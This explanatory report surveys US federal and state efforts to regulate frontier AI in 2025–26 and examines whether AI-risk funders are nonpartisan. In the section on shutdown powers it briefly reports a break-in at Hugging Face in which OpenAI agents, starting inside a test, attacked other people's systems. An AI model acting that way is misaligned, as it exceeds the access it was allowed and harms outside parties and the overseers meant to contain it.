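The most specific joint demands came in a letter to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, on 16 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group known as ARI, published it. The signatories included Common Cause and Public Citizen, which progressives generally support, and the Institute for Family Studies, which is closer to social conservatives. Advanced AI, they wrote in the letter, poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". ARI (2026) lists three measures as the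 minimum for a federal law:

- The government, not the companies, sets binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators test advanced models, and companies cannot opt out.
- States may add rules stricter than the federal ones.

Each of these rules out a compromise that somebody in Congress was considering at the time.

### The 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote doesn't prove that both parties fear AI, because the senators may have been defending states' rights and had no view on catastrophe.

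Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the moratorium, gave other reasons. She had briefly agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, but abandoned the deal, saying it could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Cruz also voted for removal once he had lost. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

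The tally overstates the agreement because it includes the moratorium's champion. Senators who did oppose the moratorium could have had many motives. It would have blocked state laws on almost every use of AI, so a vote against it could protect rules on deepfakes, hiring programs or chatbots for children. Few senators were talking about rogue agents at the time of the vote, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

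If fear of catastrophe had united 99 senators, they would have had every reason to write federal safety rules, but 17 months after the vote they had passed none. If Republicans had been defending states' rights on principle, they should have kept resisting preemption. Some did, but the administration and its allies in Congress tried again within months, threatening to limit state AI laws through the annual defense bill, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating a bill that would override some of those laws.

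The vote shows that hardly any senator was willing to defend ten years without state rules while Congress had no rules of its own. "States' rights" is too simple an explanation for that, though the objection that the vote reveals almost nothing about catastrophic risk is correct.

### Bills and talks in the Senate

Senators from both parties had proposed federal checks on frontier models before that vote. In December 2024 two Republicans, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* with two Democrats, Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review whether the most powerful models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

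Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 is stricter. It would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced system, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. A year later it was still one of many proposals. Hawley has also joined Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let victims sue when AI agents hack into their systems.

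Some Senate bills on the same dangers have sponsors from only one party. In the autumn of 2026 three Democrats, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The best chance of a law before the election was a bill that Cruz and Thune were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. People familiar with the talks told Semafor, a news site, that Jacob Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive, and that the senators might introduce the bill within days. They did not introduce it before the election.

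According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering whether the draft should let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 14 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws.

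A duty of care is flexible because it doesn't require Congress to predict which precautions will be sensible in two years. But somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. If companies set the standard and the secretary only asks to see their paperwork, the duty may change little. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared this kind of outcome, while OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. The letter to Thune and Schumer two days later insisted that government set the standards, and seems to be a direct response to the draft.

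The negotiators soon disagreed over how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) reported on 11 September in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," and said that his committee could not consider it until the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

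After the election, Cruz hoped that the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Cruz had championed the moratorium, but by November 2026 he accepted that catastrophic risk was a proper subject for federal law. He and Klobuchar had not agreed on what the law should contain.

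### Bills in the House

Several House members went further than Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar by introducing their bills. On 23 July 2026, two bipartisan pairs proposed rival approaches.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, chose a narrow one. Their AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a shutdown capability, covers a system only if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million and the company that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out what would happen after a serious incident:

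1. The company reports it to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
2. The department consults the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
3. It may then order the company to slow the system or shut it down.
4. A company that defies an emergency order faces fines of up to $20 million a day.

On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed in the lame-duck session. He had just won the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership, which gives him some influence over the agenda from January.

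The FRONTIER Act is broader. Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored it with five original cosponsors, including Florida Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale only a few companies can afford. They would have to publish information about their models, keep a plan for managing risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Larger developers would have heavier duties. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer used it only internally. By 18 November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI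 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

That partnership came under strain after the midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and let auditors examine it. It would also let states keep stricter laws.

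On 19 November a new bipartisan group, made up of Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It includes safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors emphasize different things in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy says that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework", and that Utah should have room to set its own safeguards. A Democrat who distrusts corporations and a Republican who distrusts federal control can both support this outline, as long as the eventual text satisfies both concerns. The sponsors were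 still asking experts for advice on that text.

Also in November, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues list Moran as a co-chair with Beyer and another Democrat, George Whitesides, and count more than two dozen members. The Associated Press described its founders as three Democrats. A caucus cannot pass legislation, so a Republican can join one with little political risk.

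Earlier bipartisan AI bills in the House have made little progress. Obernolte and Lieu led a task force on AI in the previous Congress, and in April 2026 they combined more than 20 proposals into the American Leadership in AI Act. They also worked together on a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which went to a committee in May 2025. By late November 2026 neither bill had reached a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

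### What the states have passed

States have enacted binding rules that Congress has not. In September 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million. Three months later New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed one with faster reporting and larger fines. Hindustan Times notes that both laws would have gone further without opposition from industry-backed groups. Newsom signed two more bills in 2026. One requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by 2028, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither includes a kill switch, which was part of a bill he vetoed in 2024.

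Both governors are Democrats, and Democrats hold large majorities in both legislatures. The laws could have passed without any Republican support, so their passage alone is not evidence that the parties agree.

Utah is a better test because Republicans dominate its legislature. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill similar to California's law. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Companies with chatbots that many minors could access would also have needed a child protection plan.

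The bill cleared a state House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia withdrew the bill, and it died in the state Senate.

Utah's Republicans supported frontier AI rules in committee, but the bill failed after a president of their own party opposed it. The committee voted before members had to choose between the bill and the White House. Fiefia suffered no visible political harm. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, although the result doesn't show that AI was the reason. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

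### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Preemption has divided the sponsors of federal bills more openly than any other issue. Congress could set a ceiling, which would stop states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which would override only weaker ones. If a federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident and a state law gave them three, a ceiling would void the three-day rule, while a floor would still require companies to meet it.

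The dispute has shaped the FRONTIER Act from the start. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked state rules for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze and warning that technology companies would use such a measure in court to strike down state protections.

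The bill the pair introduced in July dropped the time limit and covered fewer subjects. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists what states would keep, including protections for minors, laws that apply to businesses generally, and rules for companies that use AI but don't develop it. The bill would leave most state AI laws in place but affect those aimed at catastrophic risk, such as California's and New York's. Trahan's rewrite of 19 November made the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum.

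Industry supporters of a ceiling argue that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow and may conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued on 1 December that the costs fall hardest on small businesses, which might withdraw from some states. He mentioned online safety laws that require age checks while limiting the personal data companies may collect to do them. Keith (2026) reports his remarks in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Schruers's association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions.

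The argument about small businesses is weaker for frontier models, because a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations is not small. The argument is stronger for state laws on ordinary uses of AI, which the July bill mostly does not affect.

Supporters of a floor say that federal rules will become outdated if states cannot add to them. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the same panel. But he would let the federal government lead on catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. This is a possible compromise, since a dangerous model in California also threatens people in Utah, which has little power over the model's developer. A floor could still be difficult to apply, because a court would have to decide whether a state law was "more protective" if it required faster reports than the federal law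 but covered fewer kinds of incident.

The division doesn't follow party lines exactly. Maloy and Fiefia, both Utah Republicans, want states to keep their powers, as do Jacobs and Lieu. Lieu accepts that Congress may override state laws if it sets a reasonable standard, but would reject a federal ceiling. The Trump administration wants a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. Republicans who defend state laws therefore oppose their own president, which makes their support more credible but harder to keep.

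### Who could stop a model

The bills would all allow a dangerous system to be halted, but they differ on who could halt it and when. Anthropic circulated a draft privately in the autumn. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that under the draft only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The danger would have to be imminent and meet much the same test as a catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act.

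| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | How the government could stop a model | Latest position found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No deployment unless the developer takes part in government tests | Still a proposal, September 2026 |
| Senate safety draft | Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Reportedly by asking a court to block a release | Not introduced before the election; Cruz hopes for agreement in 2027 |
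| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Homeland Security order after a serious incident | In committee, 26 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) and others | Emergency order by the commerce secretary | Trahan rewriting it, November 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Emergency power against a serious and immediate danger | Outline only, 19 November 2026 |
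| Anthropic's draft | None yet | Order from a federal judge at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft, November 2026 |

A judge's review protects companies from an official who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons. Democrats who distrust Trump's appointees may value that protection too. But a court hearing might take days, and software can copy itself in minutes. Congress could address both concerns by letting an official halt a model at once and requiring a judge to confirm the order soon afterwards.

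Lieu and Moran's bill might not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face because of its wording. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models was unreleased. California's incident-reporting law didn't apply, for a similar reason. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but the commerce secretary could have issued an emergency order only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. The break-in did little economic harm.

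The strongest powers in both House bills of July might therefore not have applied to the event that did most to persuade politicians. The sponsors can fix this by covering tests that spread to other people's computers. The gap also suggests that politicians agreed on the phrase "kill switch" before they agreed on when to use one.

### Liability and children

Brad Carson co-founded Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation with Anthropic's support. He told the Economist that advocates might have to compromise to win votes from both parties, both on how easily the government could shut down a model and on whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots.

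Liability and child safety can each win support from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley's GUARD Act on children and chatbots, and Hawley, a conservative, and Murphy, a progressive, agreed on lawsuits in their bill on AI agents. Sponsors run into trouble when they put everything into one bill. Child safety could attract legislators who have never thought about loss of control, but liability could drive away others who would accept audits but think lawsuits would slow American companies down. A larger bill also gives opponents more to object to.

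A narrow bill is easier to explain, but it leaves out the harms that voters already see. The groups behind the September letter to Thune and Schumer wrote that stronger rules on children's chatbots deserved attention from Congress, but they chose to keep their minimum demands narrow and left those rules out, even though the Institute for Family Studies signed the letter. The FRONTIER Act also treats the protection of minors separately, leaving it largely to the states.

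### The votes a law would need

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They can pass a bill in the House with no Republican support, so Trahan may not need Obernolte there. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a final vote, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if every Democrat voted yes.

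Trump could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. On those numbers, a united Democratic Party would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to vote with it. The bills on frontier AI have Hawley, Maloy and Moran among their Republican sponsors, but far fewer than an override would require.

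Both parties did vote or bargain together on other AI questions after the midterms. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centers. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 20 of the 73 votes came from the Democratic side. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, after allegations that a major Nvidia customer had helped China obtain restricted chips. Electricity prices and China are old issues, and legislators know what their voters want on them. Neither measure would require an American company to let the government test its models.

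## How do AI-risk funders present their work as nonpartisan, and is the description accurate?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds more work on catastrophic risks from AI than any other philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient describes its AI policy work as bipartisan or nonpartisan. Its best-known critics have not shown that it breaks the legal rule against campaigning for candidates. The description fits its choice of grantees less well, because Good Ventures was for some time unwilling to fund some kinds of conservative advocacy. Coefficient also has views on regulation, so the description is wrong if "nonpartisan" means having none.

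Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, calls Coefficient the biggest funder in the field "by far". It counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million in the first part of 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes Coefficient as a major force in global health and animal welfare too, and reports that it has given away $7 billion in all.

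### Two reasons for staying bipartisan

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 essay by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, explains how Coefficient chooses its AI grants. The essay's three guiding principles are to concentrate on the highest-stakes risks, support experts who disagree with Coefficient and with one another, and keep the work bipartisan. Berger and Oehlsen think it is a mistake to treat safety as a partisan cause. They write that everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe and that, given how the US government makes policy, safety measures need a prospect of support from both parties.

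Everyone does benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but people who share that goal can still disagree about how much to pay for it. Suppose that a rule would halve the probability *p* of a catastrophe that would do harm *L*. On average, the rule prevents harm worth

½ × *p* × *L*

Someone who puts *p* at 10 percent should accept the rule if it costs less than 5 percent of *L*, while someone who puts *p* at 0.1 percent should accept it only if it costs less than 0.05 percent. If Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders held these two estimates, they could dread extinction equally and still disagree about any rule whose cost fell between those limits.

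The costs also fall unevenly. AI companies and their investors would pay for audits and delays, while the whole population would share the protection. Parties often fight over who should pay, so a policy with a nonpartisan goal can still become partisan.

The argument based on how Washington works is stronger. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need some Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate. A funder whose grantees knew only Democrats would have trouble finding those votes.

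That argument applies to Congress but not to every legislature that makes AI law. Berger and Oehlsen give examples of the kinds of policy work they value, some of which Coefficient has funded. They mention the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which expired without a vote, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Democrats could pass without Republican votes. In some states, then, a funder that wanted only results could do well by working with one party.

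The argument is also tactical. It gives a funder a reason to seek allies in both parties, but it isn't evidence that the funder treats both parties' ideas equally. It would be much weaker if one party won enough seats to pass laws alone.

### A new name for the AI programme

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says that some people had read the focus on risk as opposition to AI, or even to technology in general. Coefficient also wanted room to fund work on AI's benefits. A footnote adds a smaller reason, the principle of saying what you are for rather than what you are against.

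Under the new name, Coefficient kept all its funding areas and its method of judging proposals, and most of the money still goes towards preventing catastrophes. None of the stated reasons for the change involves a political party. The new name may still have been politically useful, since David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in the same month, and a programme with "risks" in its title was an easy target for similar accusations.

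Berger has also distanced Coefficient from effective altruism, which the Trump administration treats as a hostile ideology. He told Smith that the label "has a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement. He still shares its goal of using evidence to help others as much as possible, and he acknowledged that Coefficient pays for much of the movement's infrastructure.

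### Matching donors to a group's politics

A Republican legislator who reads a think tank's report may want to know who funded it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that right-of-center groups do better with recognisably right-of-center donors, just as groups working on European policy do better with European donors. It gives this as a reason for more philanthropists to enter the field.

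Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also limit the share of their income that comes from any one donor. If the limit is one half, a group can accept one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises from other donors, which is roughly the match that Coefficient describes. If the limit is one third, it can accept only 50 cents.

A conservative think tank that needed $2 million and could take at most half of its funding from Good Ventures would have to raise $1 million elsewhere. If it raised only $200,000, it could accept only $200,000 from Good Ventures and could not carry out most of its plans. A shortage of conservative donors can therefore hold back conservative work even when Good Ventures, the largest donor, is willing to fund it.

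Coefficient's advice makes sense, and following it could give conservative groups more independence from a donor they disagree with. But it could also make Coefficient's influence harder to see. Its staff advise more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, so a think tank might truthfully name a conservative donor as its funder even though Coefficient had found the project and recommended it to that donor. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient's grants on AI governance and policy, says the outside donors are independent and turn down most of his team's recommendations.

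### What other funders and grantees say of themselves

Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants and advises wealthy donors on AI and nuclear weapons, defines its independence in terms of commercial interests. It refuses money from frontier AI companies, their founders and board members, and foundations those people control. Its donors cannot direct or approve its assessments of possible grants. These rules protect Longview from the AI industry's influence, but a grantmaker could follow them and still fund only one side of politics.

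In its 2026 job notice *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, Longview Philanthropy asks applicants to build relationships with researchers and advocates "across the political spectrum" and favors candidates with experience of handling politics on both sides. It is harder to tell whether its grants are similarly balanced. Longview's private AI fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, some of them for advocacy, according to its *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview offers the report on those grants to people considering giving more than $100,000, but not to journalists or voters who want to check the fund's balance.

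Longview also depends partly on funding from Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's grant records list $15,961,273 for Longview's general support in October 2024 and another general grant of about $4 million. The two organisations make their own decisions, but because Coefficient helps fund Longview, Longview's statement that it works with both parties is weaker confirmation that AI-risk funders are nonpartisan.

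The Future of Life Institute makes the least claim to neutrality. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that AI companies should face regulation and safety standards like other industries. The institute describes itself as a charity that takes no money from AI companies and has no affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, endowed it with a large, unconditional gift in 2021. The institute says that donors have no say in its policies, except Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who sits on its board.

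The Future of Life Institute tailors its language to each political side rather than staying out of politics. For Trump's AI Action Plan, it offered recommendations to "protect the presidency from AI loss-of-control" and to promote AI without "ideological or social agendas". The institute has always been concerned with loss of control, but it probably would not have described it to a progressive audience as a threat to Trump's presidency.

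The Future of Life Institute also funds work among conservatives and religious believers. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists a faith-informed project in Utah on the ethical and spiritual side of AI. Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes another project supported by the Future of Life Institute, which prepares tools for pastors, imams and religious teachers. Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) lists $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", the largest such grant with a published amount.

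That grant affects how much weight to give the coalition letter that reached the Senate's leaders in September 2026. The Institute for Family Studies, one of the more conservative signatories, had received money to work on AI from a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute may well have signed out of conviction, since it studies marriage, parenting and technology in the home, and the funder published the grant two months before the letter. But the grant makes the institute's signature less independent as evidence of conservative concern.

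The Future of Life Institute's method was most visible at the meeting behind its Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes how about 90 people gathered at a New Orleans hotel in early January without knowing who else was coming. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, Trump supporters, and progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president. The secrecy probably made it easier to attend, because nobody had to justify in advance whom they would be meeting. It also prevented outsiders from seeing how the organisers chose the guests.

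The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center think tank, receives money from donors on both sides of politics. *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, lists two grants from Coefficient totaling $976,000, $1.7 million from the Packard Foundation, and more than $300,000 a year in both 2023 and 2024 from each of two conservative foundations, Bradley and Scaife. FAI's president, Zach Graves, told Lucas that no donor supplies more than 10 percent of its revenue. He said FAI's work helps funders form their views on AI, "not the other way around".

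Graves also argued that both parties are divided over AI, so the usual labels of left and right don't fit it well. His 10 percent limit is a better safeguard than any statement of principle, because FAI could afford to lose any one of its donors. The limit is also lower than the share that Coefficient's matching example implies for many of Coefficient's grantees. FAI published Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan's article on what should unite right and left, so it both publishes the bipartisan case and receives money meant to support it.

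### One campaign, two advertisements

On 30 June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a new advocacy group, launched a six-figure advertising campaign around Washington. The group wanted the left and the right to support AI regulation together, but it made a different advertisement for each. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes both advertisements.

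The advertisement for conservatives ran on Fox News and Newsmax. It opened with a clip from Senator Ted Cruz's podcast in which Cruz asked Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk answered, "Likely 20 percent." Steve Bannon then warned that when technology companies talk about productivity, they mean getting rid of human workers.

Viewers of MSNBC and CNN saw Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcaster, predict that AI would disrupt labor markets more than anything ever had. Sanders then said that today's jobs would be gone in 10 or 15 years.

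The campaign used people each audience already trusted. A conservative who would ignore Sanders on jobs might listen to Bannon about them. Political scientists would call these clips party cues, which are signals to supporters of which position their side holds. The Alliance was trying to send the same cue to both sides before either party had settled on a position.

Jobs were the only subject the two advertisements shared. According to The Hill, the conservative one warned of extinction, which is surprising because polls usually find that Democrats fear it more. A Fox viewer and a CNN viewer could both have come away wanting regulation, the first to prevent extinction and the second to protect jobs, but they might then have disagreed about a bill that addressed only one of those problems.

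Featuring a politician also doesn't mean that he supports the campaign. The campaign featured Cruz asking Musk a question, but Cruz was then the main supporter of the moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted the moratorium down the day after the campaign began, too soon for the advertisements to have made much difference.

Campaigns commonly write two versions of a message for different audiences. This would be dishonest only if the versions made conflicting promises, and these did not. But the method builds an alliance of people who agree on a conclusion for different reasons, which the group leaves out when it describes itself as a bridge between left and right.

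### Is the work legally nonpartisan?

A charity cannot lawfully support a candidate, though its funders can. Critics of the AI-risk funders mostly object to their influence over opinion and legislation. Neither Sacks nor the ethics experts who spoke to Politico accused the charities of campaigning for a party, and in that narrow sense the description "nonpartisan" has held up.

The funders do their political spending outside the charities. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, lists a separate political arm called the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Judging whether that arm is partisan would require knowing which candidates or measures it supported.

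Moskovitz's own giving is much easier to judge. In 2016 he pledged $20 million to Hillary Clinton and Democratic groups to help defeat Trump, which would have made him the third-largest donor of that election, according to Fortune (2016). In a statement quoted in The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Pledges $20M to Help Beat Donald Trump*, he wrote that he and Tuna had always voted for the Democratic nominee but considered themselves "independent thinkers" and had never endorsed a candidate before. The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats* later put his total giving that year at $35 million and reported that party officials feared he would lose interest once Trump was gone.

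He did not. LittleSis, a database of the connections between wealthy people and institutions, listed these donations from him in April 2024:

| Recipient | What it is | Amount listed |
|---|---|---|
| Future Forward USA PAC | Super PAC for Democratic presidential candidates | $46.9 million |
| Priorities USA Action | Democratic super PAC | $6 million |
| LCV Victory Fund | Electoral arm of the League of Conservation Voters | $4.5 million |
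| Senate Majority PAC | Super PAC for Senate Democrats | $3.5 million |
| For Our Future | Union-backed progressive super PAC | $2.5 million |
| ColorOfChange.org PAC | Committee of a racial-justice group | $1.7 million |

These six come to about $65 million, all for Democrats or their allies. Lucas, citing the Financial Times, reports that Moskovitz gave $38 million to Future Forward to support Kamala Harris in 2024. Some of that $38 million may already be in the table, so adding it to the total could count it twice.

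Giving to Democrats doesn't make a person's charity partisan. Moskovitz also funds malaria vaccines, which people don't generally regard as a Democratic project. But a Republican legislator has a fair reason to ask more questions if he learns that one of his party's biggest opponents supports the expert in front of him. Coefficient had this problem in mind when it advised right-of-center groups to find right-of-center donors.

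### Does the money reach both sides?

In November 2024, Muehlhauser posted on a forum for effective altruists, under the name lukeprog, to correct what he saw as misconceptions about what his organisation, Coefficient, funds (*lukeprog's Quick takes*, 2024). He wrote that preventing AI catastrophes is neither a liberal nor a conservative goal, and that nearly all the American work Coefficient funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan and engaged with policymakers from both parties.

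He also conceded that most people who work on AI policy, whether or not his organisation funds them, are left of center and know more people on the left, so he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected. He said his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to several donors.

A reader noticed that Muehlhauser had not named Good Ventures among those donors. Muehlhauser explained that Good Ventures had earlier told his organisation it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said they might shift. He rejected a stronger claim then circulating on the forum, that his organisation would not fund policy work even slightly to the right of center.

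His critics thought this limit was enough to push the whole field leftward. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Good Ventures supplies nearly all the money that Coefficient directs.
2. Other donors turn down most of the projects that Coefficient sends them.
3. A project that Good Ventures won't consider is therefore much less likely to find money.
4. People starting new groups know this, so they avoid working with the right.
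5. The groups that do get started lean left, and AI safety comes to look like a left-wing cause.

One critic put Good Ventures' share of the funding at 95 percent or more. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own team, and the critic later allowed that the share could be much lower in AI governance and policy. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion across the whole organisation in 2025, with over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore supplied about four-fifths. That is less than the critic's estimate for 2024, but still enough for its preferences to matter a great deal.

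On the later steps, Muehlhauser answered that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-center work on catastrophic AI risk, but that his team had searched for years and found only a few projects that met its standard. He invited anyone with a better one to apply. He added that Good Ventures did fund work that engages Republicans, such as fellowships that place technical experts in congressional offices.

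Both sides could be describing the field accurately. If nobody expects the largest donor to support conservative advocacy, few people will give up a job to start a conservative group. A grantmaker who then looks for proposals will find hardly any and conclude that money isn't the problem. Unclear limits on what the donor will fund make this worse, because founders can't tell whether their projects qualify. The shortage Muehlhauser found is evidence that an extra million dollars would not have helped much in 2024, but it cannot show that the donor's limits had no effect on the number of proposals.

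AI-risk funders have supported at least one plainly right-of-center group, FAI, which rules out the most extreme version of the complaint. Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 to FAI for policy research and advocacy on AI safety, though "recommended" doesn't specify whether Good Ventures or another donor paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn, gave FAI $189,000 in July 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, an unofficial list of grants. These sums were small. The Coefficient grants to FAI that Lucas reports add up to about 0.3 percent of what Coefficient's AI fund granted in 2025 alone.

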